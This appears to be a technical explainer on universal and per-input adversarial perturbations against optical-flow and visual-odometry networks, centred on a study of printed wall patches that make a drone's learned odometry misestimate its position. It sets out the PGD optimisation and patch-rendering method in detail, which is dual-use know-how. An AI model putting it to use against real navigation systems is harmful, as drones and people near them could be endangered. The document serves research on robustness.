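# Universal and per-input adversarial perturbations in motion estimation

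## Motion estimation and the two kinds of perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a neural network to make errors. Someone who knows the network can compute a per-input perturbation, which is made for one particular input, or a universal perturbation, which is a single change that works across a whole collection of inputs. Most research on both kinds concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category. Motion estimation networks instead take in two or more images and output measurements, such as how far a camera has moved and turned or how far each pixel has shifted. A drone that navigates by camera may rely on those measurements to determine its position. The weakness is more serious if a fixed perturbation also causes errors on routes it was not optimised for, and the size of those errors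 has to be measured.

### What the networks take in and put out

Visual odometry is the estimation of a camera's own movement from successive images. *TartanVO* (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020) describes a typical learned system. It takes two consecutive frames from a single camera and estimates the camera's translation and rotation between them, each in three dimensions. A matching network first estimates where each part of the earlier frame has moved to in the later one, and a pose network converts these displacements into camera motion. Training reduces the error in the estimated motion plus a weighted error in the estimated displacements. With a single camera, a short step past near objects can produce the same images as a long step past distant ones, so TartanVO recovers only the direction of the translation. At test time, Wang and colleagues take its length from the true motion.

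Chaining the steps gives a trajectory, so an error in one step carries into later positions. If the first estimate on a straight 100-metre path has a heading error of one degree, the computed endpoint is about 1.7 metres from the true one, even if every later estimate is perfect.

Other designs drop the intermediate displacements. *Monocular Visual Odometry without Calibration or Test-time Optimization* (2025) presents a network that goes from pixels to camera pose in a single pass. Nearly all of these systems are deterministic and give one answer for each pair of frames. *PoseFM* (Kuczkowski and Ruotsalainen, 2026) is an exception. Its network starts from a random pose and transforms it step by step into an estimate, so repeated runs give a spread of possible motions. Kuczkowski and Ruotsalainen still report the mean of ten runs as the final answer, so the error can be computed as usual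 by comparing that mean with the true motion.

Optical flow is the displacement field itself, the quantity that TartanVO computes on the way to a pose. Ruzicka, Pflugfelder and Cremers (2026), in *FlyingDrones*, define it as a function that gives each pixel $(x,y)$ a horizontal and a vertical displacement, $\mathbf{F}(x,y)=(u,v)$. The usual measure of accuracy is the endpoint error, the length of the difference between the predicted and the true displacement, averaged over pixels:

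$$\mathrm{EPE}=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\Omega}\left\|\mathbf{F}_{\text{pred}}(x,y)-\mathbf{F}_{\text{true}}(x,y)\right\|_2 .$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pixels. If a pixel moved three pixels right and four down and the network predicts no movement, its endpoint error is five pixels.

Both tasks are regression tasks, so the output is a continuous quantity rather than a label. An attack on a classifier either changes the category or fails, and researchers count the successes. For a motion network, they have to measure how large the error becomes, and the error is not zero even without an attack. At a resolution of 1920 by 1080, Ruzicka and colleagues found that the best network in each of 16 design families misjudged the motion of small drones by 1.6 to 5.1 pixels on unaltered images. An attack that leaves the error at six pixels has therefore added 4.4 pixels to the error of the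 most accurate of these networks but only 0.9 to that of the least accurate. Researchers can still get a yes-or-no count by setting a threshold. One common rule marks a pixel as an outlier when its error exceeds both three pixels and five per cent of the true displacement. But the cut-offs are conventions, and a perturbation that raises the error of many pixels from 2.9 to 3.1 looks more destructive under that rule than it is.

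Studies also differ in what they measure the error against. Some compare the attacked output with the true motion, and others compare it with the network's output on the clean images. The two errors are nearly equal when the network is accurate, but they can differ when it is not, because a large change to a bad estimate may bring it closer to the true motion.

### Norm bounds and projected gradient descent

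Without a size limit, a perturbation could replace the whole picture, so every experiment uses an allowed set $S$ of perturbations. For whole-image perturbations the limit is usually a norm bound, $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ lists the change at every pixel. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change, so a bound of 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets every pixel value change by up to 10 levels. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and bounding it allows large changes in a few places or slight changes everywhere. Patches may take any printable colour but must stay within one region of the image or on one flat surface in the scene.

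The standard way to search the allowed set is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for classifiers, and it carries over to motion networks once an error in the estimated motion takes the place of the classification loss. Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the true motion and $\ell$ for the error. Each iteration computes

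$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_S\!\left(\delta^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta^{k}),\,y\big)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta\,\ell$ tells, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. The sign keeps only that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The projection $\Pi_S$ then returns the result to the nearest allowed perturbation, which under an $\ell_\infty$ bound means clipping each value to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. (The method climbs the error, which is the same as descending its negative; hence the name.)

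An attack that computes the gradient needs access to the network's internals. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

### One perturbation for each input, or one for all

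Universal perturbations come from image classification. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016, usually dated 2017 after its conference publication) found that a single small pattern could change the label of most natural images. Their algorithm went through images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, the algorithm added the smallest extra change that succeeded and projected the sum back inside the norm bound. By 2020, the idea had spread to segmentation, speech recognition and depth estimation, which is a regression task, as Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) describe in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

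Later work mostly replaced that procedure with direct optimisation, and this is the form that suits motion networks. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with true motions $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the two objectives are

$$\text{per-input:}\quad \delta_i^\star=\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)\quad\text{for each } i,$$

$$\text{universal:}\quad \delta^\star=\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

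Both lines use the same network, error and allowed set, but a universal perturbation uses one $\delta$ for every input. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) therefore treat universality as a constraint on an ordinary perturbation in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. To meet this constraint, PGD only has to sum the gradients from all the inputs before taking the sign. In the odometry experiments in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues, 2022), the per-input attack is the universal attack run on a single trajectory.

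Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues required a universal perturbation to flip the labels of most images. When an attack maximizes a sum of errors instead, a few inputs can make that sum large. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem for classifiers, whose training loss has no upper limit, by capping each image's contribution. Errors in pixels or metres have no natural upper limit either, so a universal attack can produce a high average error by causing large errors on a few inputs while hardly affecting many others.

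Sharing can never help on the inputs used for the optimisation, provided that the optimisation is exact. Write $\ell_i(\delta)$ for the error on input $i$. No $\delta$ can push $\ell_i$ above its own maximum, so summing over the inputs gives

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\sum_i \ell_i(\delta)\ \le\ \sum_i\max_{\delta\in S}\ell_i(\delta).$$

Equality holds only when a single perturbation is the best possible for every input. A made-up example with two frame pairs and three available perturbations shows the usual situation.

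| Perturbation | Error on pair 1 (pixels) | Error on pair 2 (pixels) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each pair uses A on pair 1 and B on pair 2, for a mean error of 8.5. An attacker who must use the same perturbation on both pairs picks C, which is not the best for either pair, and gets a mean error of 6.0.

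The inequality also assumes that both kinds of attack have the same allowed set of perturbations, which is not always true of published results. Shafahi and colleagues point out that universal attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly use an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 10, while a per-image bound of 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinary classifier considerably. Comparing results across those two bounds would hide most of the effectiveness lost by using one perturbation for every input.

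### When the order breaks

PGD does not solve either problem exactly. The error has many local maxima as a function of the perturbation, and the one PGD reaches depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that this matters little. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it reached maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though their evidence came from classifiers of small images.

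It does not seem to carry over fully to optical flow. *CosPGD* (2023) compares plain PGD with another white-box attack, also called CosPGD, on RAFT, a widely used flow network that refines its estimate over repeated updates. The two attacks perform about equally in the first few iterations, but from the tenth onwards CosPGD is clearly stronger on two standard datasets. The error PGD reaches on one input is therefore a lower bound on the error a per-input perturbation could cause, and perhaps not a tight one.

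*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) reports a case where the expected order reversed. A flow network takes two frames, and a universal attack can use a separate pattern for each frame or the same pattern for both. Since the separate patterns could be identical, the best separate pair must do at least as well as the best shared pattern on the inputs used to optimise it. Yet the shared pattern brought the network's output closer to the attack's target. The paper tentatively suggests that optimising in batches overfits to the batches, and that making one pattern work on both frames forces it to be more general. This explanation is plausible, and it shows that the expected order can fail when the optimiser stops short of the maximum or when a perturbation is tested on inputs other than those used to optimise it.

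If a universal perturbation beats per-input ones on the same inputs and under the same bound, it is therefore a sign that the per-input search was weak. In principle, starting each per-input search from the universal perturbation and keeping the best result prevents this. Smaller shortfalls are harder to notice. If the per-input search misses a fifth of the achievable error but still beats the universal perturbation, the results look normal even though they make the universal perturbation seem stronger by comparison than it is.

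### Sharing, unseen inputs and other networks

A universal perturbation can lose effectiveness in several ways, and it helps to measure each separately. The error it causes may fall because one perturbation must serve all the inputs used to optimise it, fall further on inputs held back from the optimisation, and fall again on a different network.

The retained share is a convenient measure for comparing the two kinds of perturbation. It is the error that a universal perturbation adds to the clean error, divided by the error that per-input perturbations add.

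$$R=\frac{E_{\text{universal}}-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{per-input}}-E_{\text{clean}}}$$

In the made-up case above, $R=(6-1)/(8.5-1)$, or 67 per cent, so sharing reduced the damage by a third. Suppose C is then applied to new frame pairs, where the clean error is again 1 and per-input perturbations would again reach 8.5, but C raises the error only to 4. The retained share falls to $3/7.5$, or 40 per cent. This further drop of 27 percentage points is due to the new inputs.

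Subtracting the clean error matters. If the network's error on unaltered images were already 4 pixels, the ratio of the attacked errors, 6 to 8.5, would still be 71 per cent, but the retained share would be $2/4.5$, or 44 per cent. The measure is unstable when per-input perturbations add little error, and it turns negative if the universal perturbation reduces the error. It is also too high when the per-input search misses the strongest perturbations, because the denominator is then too small.

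Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues already tested universal perturbations on unseen images separately from testing them on other networks. They optimised on 10,000 images and tested on 50,000 others. Across six classifiers and two norms, the proportion of changed labels never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points between the two sets, and in a few cases it rose. The optimisation set was large, however, and with only 500 images the perturbation for GoogLeNet changed just over 30 per cent of the held-out labels, against 79 per cent with the full set. Motion experiments tend to be closer to the smaller size; Nemcovsky and colleagues, for instance, used 100 simulated flights. The 2016 results do not show how much sharing one perturbation across images reduces its effect, because they include no per-image attack at the same bound for comparison.

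Perturbations lost more of their effect when the network changed. A pattern computed for the classifier VGG-19 changed 78 per cent of labels on that network and between 54 and 74 per cent on the five others. One computed for GoogLeNet dropped from 79 per cent to between 39 and 46. Shafahi and colleagues and Chaubey and colleagues both describe such transfer as good, but Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer much less effectively than per-image ones. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label, while Park and colleagues counted only images classified as a chosen wrong category and had per-image perturbations for comparison. A universal pattern can change many labels on a second network and still lose more of its effect in transfer than a per-image one would.

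### What counts as one input

The meaning of "per-input" depends on what counts as an input. In classification an input is an image, but in motion estimation it may be a frame pair, a trajectory or a whole scene. Flow studies usually work with frame pairs, while Nemcovsky and colleagues optimise for a trajectory. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model that reconstructs camera positions and scene shape from many views at once, so an input is the full set of views.

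Even a wall patch optimised for a single flight has the same printed pattern in every frame, seen from a different distance and angle each time, so it already satisfies a sharing constraint across the frames of that flight. If each frame could carry its own pattern, the best achievable error would be at least as large, because repeating one pattern would still be an option. A per-trajectory patch is therefore already weaker than patterns chosen frame by frame, and the retained share, which compares it with a universal patch, does not include that loss.

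In a video, every frame except the first and last belongs to two pairs, as the later image in one and the earlier image in the other. An attack that optimises whole-image perturbations pair by pair may give such a frame two different perturbations, which no single altered recording could contain. The error this attack causes is a reasonable upper reference for separate pairs, but it is too high for the full sequence.

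Universality is then a matter of degree. Park and colleagues treat it this way for classifiers, fitting one perturbation to groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 images. Motion studies fit their per-input perturbations to different amounts of data, some to a single frame pair and others to a whole trajectory. A universal perturbation that retains 70 per cent of the per-input effect is therefore a stronger result when the per-input perturbation was fitted to a single frame pair than when it was fitted to a whole trajectory.

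## How a patch is optimised for one flight or for a hundred

Nemcovsky and colleagues compare the two kinds of perturbation on a set of drone flights facing a wall. They optimise a separate patch for each flight and a single patch for all of them, then measure how far the estimated position ends up from the true one. Earlier attacks on regression networks mostly altered a single image, whereas these patches are part of the scene and appear in every frame. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a later study of attacks on drones, notes that this attack differs from the others it reviews by accounting for image sequences and changing view angles.

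### Drawing one patch into every frame

To improve a pattern by gradient steps, the optimiser needs to compute how each frame would look with that pattern on the wall. Rendering the whole 3D scene again after every small change would take too long. Nemcovsky and colleagues instead prepare two versions of each frame in advance, $I^0$ with the patch area at its darkest and $I^1$ with it at its brightest, and compute the frame for any pattern $P$ from those two:

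$$I^P = H(P) * (I^1 - I^0) + I^0 .$$

At each point, the pattern has a value between 0 and 1 for each colour. $H$ is a homography, the mapping from a flat surface to its image in a camera. It keeps straight lines straight but can turn a square seen at an angle into an irregular four-sided shape. It depends only on where the camera is relative to the patch, so computing it once per frame is enough. The star means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

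Suppose a pixel on a shaded part of the wall has a brightness of 0.1 in the dark image and 0.5 in the bright one. A patch value of 0.25 gives $0.25\times(0.5-0.1)+0.1=0.2$. For a sunlit pixel, which might have values of 0.2 and 0.9, the same patch value gives 0.375. Outside the patch the two images are identical, so the formula returns the original pixel. Occlusion masks keep any object in front of the wall in front of the patch as well.

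The dark and bright images also limit the perturbation. Nemcovsky and colleagues set no bound $\varepsilon$ beyond the range from 0 to 1, so the pattern can take any colour that the surface could show in that light. The formula is linear in $P$, which makes the gradient easy to compute. A small rise in a patch value raises the matching pixel by that amount times $I^1-I^0$, so spots in deep shade, where the two images differ little, have little influence. The formula ignores the light that a bright pattern would reflect onto its surroundings, but this effect is probably small for a board on an outdoor wall.

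Real footage is harder because nobody can fly a drone along exactly the same path twice, once past a black board and once past a white one. In the real recordings, four ArUco markers (printed black-and-white squares that software can locate in a picture) showed the patch area. Nemcovsky and colleagues estimated the dark and bright limits from the pixel values in that area and scaled them by the lightness of the original frame to allow for uneven lighting. They then used the same formula to draw the patterns into the recorded frames, so the tests on real data combine real images and camera movement with a computed patch.

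### From step errors to a wrong position

For each pair of consecutive frames, an odometry network estimates a rotation $R_t$ and a translation $q_t$. The usual way to chain such steps is to write each one as a $4\times4$ matrix and multiply:

$$\begin{pmatrix}R_0&q_0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}R_1&q_1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}R_0R_1&q_0+R_0q_1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product rotates $q_1$ by $R_0$ before adding it, because each translation is relative to the direction in which the camera was facing at the time. After $L$ steps the accumulated position is

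$$q=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}R_0R_1\cdots R_{t-1}\,q_t ,$$

and the attack aims to maximise the deviation $\|\hat q-q\|_2$, the distance between the estimated and the true final position. (Nemcovsky and colleagues call this a root-mean-square deviation, though for a single trajectory the formula is the plain distance.) They report it as a percentage of the distance travelled.

Accumulation changes what makes a perturbation strong. Suppose that each of 60 steps has a position error of 1 cm. If all the errors $e_t$ point the same way, the final position is off by 60 cm. If their directions are random and independent, most of the error cancels. The expected squared length of their sum is

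$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_t e_t\Big\|^2=\sum_t\|e_t\|^2+\sum_{s\neq t}\mathbb{E}[e_s\cdot e_t]=60\ \text{cm}^2,$$

since the cross terms average to zero, and the typical deviation is $\sqrt{60}$, or about 8 cm. Errors of the same size thus differ almost eightfold in their effect, and the ratio grows with the square root of the number of steps. A patch that causes a modest error in a constant direction can do more damage over a flight than one that causes larger errors in changing directions. An attack on a single frame pair never meets this distinction, so the strongest perturbation for separate pairs need not be the strongest for a trajectory.

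Rotation errors build up faster, because an early one turns every later step. Over 60 steps of 17 cm with a rotation error of 0.1 degrees in each, errors that all turn the same way leave the heading 6 degrees off and the final position about 52.5 cm off. If each error turns left or right at random, the typical deviation is again about 8 cm. When the errors are aligned, the deviation is proportional to the number of steps for translation and grows roughly with the square of that number for rotation, as long as the total turn stays small.

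The final deviation does not capture all the damage an attack can do. It is zero when the estimated path bends away from the true one and comes back by the end, and it does not include a rotation error in the last step. It measures distance regardless of direction, so the attack is untargeted and maximises the error without steering the estimate to a chosen place.

### The target network and the true step length

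The attack targets TartanVO, a network whose matching stage turns a pair of 640 by 448 images into a displacement field of 160 by 112. Its pose stage receives only that field and the camera's optical parameters, so a patch can affect the estimated motion only by changing the estimated displacements. Both stages are differentiable, so the gradient of the final deviation can pass back through every step of the flight to the patch.

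Wang and colleagues trained TartanVO entirely on synthetic images, more than 400,000 of them, and tested it on real ones. On four sequences from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, its position drifted by 5.5 per cent on average over stretches of 100 to 800 metres, compared with 12.2 per cent for ORB-SLAM, an established geometry-based system. Its rotation was much less accurate, drifting by about 3 degrees per 100 metres compared with 0.3 for ORB-SLAM, which is a weakness even on clean images because rotation errors accumulate.

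TartanVO also never revises an earlier estimate, whereas systems for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) usually do. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) makes this distinction when discussing the patch study, noting that SLAM aims at a globally consistent trajectory and map, and that odometry is just one of its components. An error that a SLAM system might later correct stays in TartanVO's trajectory. However, odometry errors may also corrupt a SLAM system's map.

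Nemcovsky and colleagues give the network the true length of each step, as Wang and colleagues did in their tests. They justify this by arguing that an autonomous vehicle can usually estimate its step lengths reasonably well from its speed.

With this choice, the patch can make the drone appear to move in a wrong direction or turn wrongly, but not to move faster or slower. For a step of 17 cm, a position error of 1 cm requires a direction error of about 3.4 degrees. The estimated path has the same length and starting point as the true path, so their endpoints can be at most two path lengths apart, a deviation of 200 per cent. This limits how much any single flight can add to a sum of errors, whereas errors in metres generally have no upper limit. A system that estimated its own step lengths would also be open to errors in scale, which remains a difficulty for newer designs. *ZeroVO* (Lai,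 2025) names real-world scale among the ambiguities that have led builders of single-camera odometry to rely on strong assumptions.

### Two training criteria

Nemcovsky and colleagues measure success by the final deviation but do not optimise it directly. They use two smoother criteria that also take in parts of the flight. Write $D_{i,j}$ for the deviation over the stretch from frame $i$ to frame $j$, with the estimated and true paths starting together at frame $i$. The from-start criterion adds up the deviations over all stretches that begin at the first frame:

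$$\ell_{\text{RMS}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{0,l}.$$

The all-stretches criterion also includes those that begin later. It averages over all stretches of the same length and then adds up the averages:

$$\ell_{\text{MPRMS}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{L-l+1}\sum_{i=0}^{L-l}D_{i,i+l}.$$

For a flight of three steps, these come to

$$\ell_{\text{RMS}}=D_{0,1}+D_{0,2}+D_{0,3},$$

$$\ell_{\text{MPRMS}}=\frac{D_{0,1}+D_{1,2}+D_{2,3}}{3}+\frac{D_{0,2}+D_{1,3}}{2}+D_{0,3}.$$

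Both criteria count deviations along the way, even if the estimated path later bends back. Averaging within each length keeps the many short stretches from outweighing the few long ones. A flight of 60 frames has 1,770 stretches, of which 59 are single steps and only one is the whole flight.

The criteria weight the parts of a flight very differently. If all the errors point the same way, they add up. In the three-step flight, the from-start criterion then weights the errors of the three steps by 3, 2 and 1, and the all-stretches criterion weights them by about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.8. With 59 steps, the from-start criterion gives the first step 59 times the weight of the last. The all-stretches criterion gives the middle step about nine times the weight of the first or last step, which is also uneven but does not favour the start.

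Nemcovsky and colleagues expected the all-stretches criterion to generalise better to unseen flights because it takes account of partial trajectories that may not matter for the full one. A patch optimised only for error measured from the first frame can gain most of its effect from an early rotation error, which depends on how the pattern looks in the opening frames. That error may not recur in a flight that starts from another position, because the opening views are different. The all-stretches criterion also uses every later frame as a starting point, so each flight supplies many shorter ones to optimise on. This is a disadvantage for the flights used in the optimisation, since the patch is partly optimised for stretches that have little effect on the final position.

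The extra starting points are not very diverse, though. At a speed of 5 metres per second and 30 frames per second, a stretch that begins at frame 20 starts only about 3.3 metres further along the same path, so it adds mostly closer views of the patch and hardly any from new angles.

The idea resembles ordinary practice in testing odometry. The KITTI odometry benchmark computes errors over all possible subsequences of set lengths from 100 to 800 metres, so that a system's rank does not depend on chance errors near the start.

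### One algorithm, with one flight or many

In their universal attack, Nemcovsky and colleagues optimise a patch with projected gradient descent on a set of training flights and keep the version that performs best on a set of selection flights.

1. Start from a patch of random values between 0 and 1.
2. For every training flight, draw the patch into all frames, estimate the motions, and compute the gradient of the training criterion with respect to the patch. Add up the gradients of all the flights.
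3. Move each patch value by a fixed step in the direction of the sign of that sum, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Draw the new patch into the selection flights and add up the selection criterion over them. Keep the patch if the total is the highest so far.
5. Return to the gradient computation until 100 iterations are complete, and output the patch kept.

The per-trajectory attack is this procedure with the same single flight in both sets, so each sum has one term. Everything else is the same in both attacks, including the starting patch, the update, the clipping, the rule for keeping the best patch and the allowed set. This makes the study well suited to measuring the retained share, because differences in the norm bound or the optimiser cannot explain a difference in the results.

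Both approaches also need the same amount of computation, 10,000 gradients for 100 flights. A universal patch takes 100 iterations with one gradient per flight in each, while separate patches take 100 runs of 100 iterations with one gradient in each.

Sharing one patch across flights affects the algorithm in two places. First, a universal run sums the flights' gradients. Suppose that for one spot on the patch, three flights have gradients of $+5$, $-1$ and $-1$. The sum is $+3$, so the spot becomes lighter, although two of the three flights would have a larger error if it became darker. In separate runs, the spot would become lighter for the first flight and darker for the other two. Second, sharing affects the choice of the final patch. The error can rise and fall from one iteration to the next, so a per-trajectory run keeps the patch from the best iteration for its own flight, while a universal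 run has to choose one iteration for all of them.

Neither attack is sure to find the strongest patch, because each run has a single random starting point and 100 iterations. The from-start criterion used in training also differs from the final deviation that Nemcovsky and colleagues report, so even a patch that maximised the criterion might not give the largest final deviation. The rule that a shared patch cannot beat per-flight patches on the flights used for optimisation therefore holds for an exact search on a single criterion, but only approximately for the reported numbers.

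Much the same method is still used on other kinds of robot. *DRIFT* (2026) optimises a patch against networks that turn camera images into robot-arm movements. It starts from a uniform grey patch and runs 500 iterations, clipping the patch values after each one. To make the patch universal, it draws the images for every iteration from a pool of 696 frames. The patch has a fixed place in the image, so the method needs no homography. Its objective concerns a single step of the network's computation rather than an accumulated path.

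### Keeping the test flights apart

The simulated set has 100 flights in an urban scene, ten from each of ten starting positions. Each flight lasts two seconds and covers nearly 10 metres. The patch is a 30-metre square on the side of a building and fills 22 per cent of the image on average. The starting positions lie on a ring 50 metres out from the wall. The ring has a radius of about 8.8 metres, calculated from the angles that Nemcovsky and colleagues give, so neighbouring positions are about 5.4 metres apart.

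Flights from the same position differ only in a gentle turn, whose rate is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 degrees a second. Over two seconds, the camera typically turns about 6 degrees. If the direction of flight turns with the camera, the endpoint moves sideways by roughly half a metre. A random split of the 100 flights would therefore put near-copies of the test flights among the flights used to optimise the patch.

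For the in-sample test, Nemcovsky and colleagues optimise, select and test on all 100 flights. For the out-of-sample test, they divide the flights by starting position into ten groups. They use one group for testing, another for selecting the best patch, and the remaining eight for computing gradients. They repeat this ten times with a different test group each time, so the out-of-sample figure is an average over ten universal patches, each optimised on about 80 flights and tested on about ten. Without a separate selection group, the best of 100 candidate patches would be chosen by its effect on the test flights, which would overstate its effectiveness.

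This protection does not cover the choice between versions of the attack. Either of the two criteria can be used for training and either for selection, which gives four versions, and the headline figure comes from the version with the best test result. With only four candidates, the bias from this choice is probably small.

"Unseen" also has a narrow meaning here. The test flights have the same wall, lighting, speed and camera as the others, and at least one of the two positions next to each test flight on the ring belongs to the optimisation set. The split can show whether a patch still works from a viewpoint a few metres away, but not whether it would work in another street.

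The design allows a direct comparison with the per-trajectory patches. Every flight appears in a test group exactly once, so the out-of-sample average covers the same 100 flights as the in-sample averages. The retained share can therefore be calculated in both cases by dividing by the error that the per-trajectory patches add.

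## What the patch did on known, unseen, closed-loop and real flights

When Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of 100 simulated flights, TartanVO's estimate of the final position was off by an average of 103 per cent of the distance travelled. A single universal patch optimised on all 100 flights caused an average deviation of 80 per cent. On flights from starting positions left out of the optimisation, universal patches caused an average deviation of 61 per cent. The flights are nearly 10 metres long, so a 61 per cent deviation puts the estimated endpoint about 6 metres from the true one.

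### How much of the error one patch keeps

Nemcovsky and colleagues also give each deviation as a multiple of the clean one. It is 3.99 times the clean deviation for the per-trajectory patches, 3.11 times for the universal patch on known flights, and 2.37 times on unseen starting positions. Dividing each deviation by its multiple gives a clean error of about 26 per cent in all three cases, and the retained shares follow from that:

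$$R_{\text{known}}=\frac{80-25.8}{103-25.8}\approx 70\%,\qquad R_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{61-25.8}{103-25.8}\approx 46\%.$$

Using one patch for every known flight therefore reduces the added error by 30 per cent, and moving to new starting positions reduces it by a further 24 percentage points.

TartanVO receives the true length of every step, so only its directions can be wrong. If an estimated path were straight but its heading were wrong by an angle $\theta$, its endpoint would be off by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times the distance travelled. A deviation of 103 per cent then corresponds to a heading error of 62 degrees, 80 per cent to 47 degrees and 61 per cent to 36 degrees, compared with 15 degrees for the clean flights. Estimated paths usually bend, so these angles only give a sense of scale. Because the step lengths are given, the attack cannot change the predicted distance travelled, although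 *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* describes the attack as harming that distance.

Because any single flight is limited to 200 per cent, the damage cannot have been confined to a few flights. The universal patch raised the average on the 100 known flights by 54 points, or 5,400 points in total, so at least 27 of them must have got worse. The same reasoning gives at least 18 flights for unseen starting positions. The true numbers are probably much higher, since a flight reaches the limit only if the estimate points exactly backwards.

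The retained shares also depend on how good the search for per-trajectory patches was. If a better search had raised those patches' average from 103 to 120 per cent, the retained shares would have fallen to 58 and 37 per cent. But a better search might also strengthen the universal patch, so the size of this error is hard to estimate.

### The blank wall and the shuffled patch

In the clean flights, the building still has the 30-metre square on it, at its darkest. This blank area covers about a fifth of the image and gives the network little to match from frame to frame. That may be one reason the clean error is so large for a network that drifted by only 5.5 per cent on driving recordings.

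The slow approach to a distant wall may be another. The drone moves 17 cm per frame at a distance of 40 to 50 metres, so with the study's camera, a point at the edge of the patch shifts by only about half a pixel between frames. A small error in the estimated displacements can then cause a large error in the estimated direction, with or without an attack.

Nemcovsky and colleagues compared the attack with the same square filled with the brightest possible surface, patches of random values, and random rearrangements of the universal patch. All of these gave a slightly smaller deviation than the dark square. A rearranged patch has the same colours in the same amounts as the original, so colour alone cannot explain the deviation of 80 per cent. This supports their conclusion that the structure of the patch matters.

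It also suggests that the dark square is a slightly unfavourable baseline. If a more ordinary surface gave a clean error of 20 per cent, the retained shares would be 72 and 49 per cent, so the choice of baseline has little effect on them.

The shuffled patches used as controls look like noise, without large shapes or repeated motifs, so they cannot show whether the optimised pattern is special or whether other bold, regular patterns would also confuse the network. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take the second possibility seriously in *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*. They photographed small objects on a printed disc and used networks to estimate the camera positions from five pictures. The disc was made up of identical wedges, so it looked much the same from every side.

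On an ordinary tabletop, DUSt3R, a network that predicts a 3D position for every pixel, estimated the rotation between cameras to within 15 degrees for all camera pairs. On an unoptimised disc made from slices of the tabletop texture, it did so for 32 per cent of pairs. The pattern had to repeat in a way that matched how the cameras were arranged. Woven fabric and tile patterns, though regular, had little effect in simulated tests. For the wall patches, a fairer control would therefore be a set of unoptimised patterns with large shapes, such as advertisements or rows of identical windows.

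### The better criterion depends on the test

On known flights, the best universal patch came from using the from-start criterion both to compute the gradients and to select the final patch. The per-trajectory patches were also strongest when optimised on that criterion, but the selection criterion made almost no difference to them.

On unseen starting positions the order reversed, and patches optimised on the all-stretches criterion caused larger deviations, as Nemcovsky and colleagues had expected. Selecting the final patch by the from-start criterion was still slightly better. This makes sense because selection already uses separate flights, and the from-start criterion is closer to the deviation the study reports.

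The same pairing of criteria was best for all three patch sizes that Nemcovsky and colleagues tried and in the closed-loop flights. These tests share a scene and some of the same flights, so they are not independent confirmations. The real recordings are a better check, and there too the all-stretches criterion gave the strongest patches on unseen flights. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one dataset, and the headline figure is less likely to be just a lucky result among four versions of the attack.

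The reversal complicates the comparison between 80 and 61 per cent, because the patches were optimised on different criteria. Using the from-start criterion throughout would give 80 per cent on known flights and less than 61 on unseen ones, so new starting positions would reduce the effect by more than 19 points. The loss would be less than 19 points with the all-stretches criterion throughout, because the figure for known flights would be below 80. The retained shares of 70 and 46 per cent are for the best attack available in each situation.

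### Smaller patches

Nemcovsky and colleagues repeated the test on unseen starting positions with smaller squares and left the rest of the original area dark.

| Side of the patch | Average part of the image covered | Deviation | Multiple of the clean error | Points added to the clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22.2% | 61% | 2.37 | 35 |
| 22.5 m | 10.2% | 48% | 1.84 | 22 |
| 18.75 m | 7.5% | 31% | 1.20 | 5 |

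The effect falls unevenly. Reducing the coverage from 22.2 to 10.2 per cent removes a little over a third of the added error. The next reduction removes only about a quarter of the remaining coverage but three quarters of the remaining effect. (The coverage reported for the smaller squares is lower than their dimensions imply, which would be about 12.5 and 8.7 per cent, but the drop is just as abrupt with those values.)

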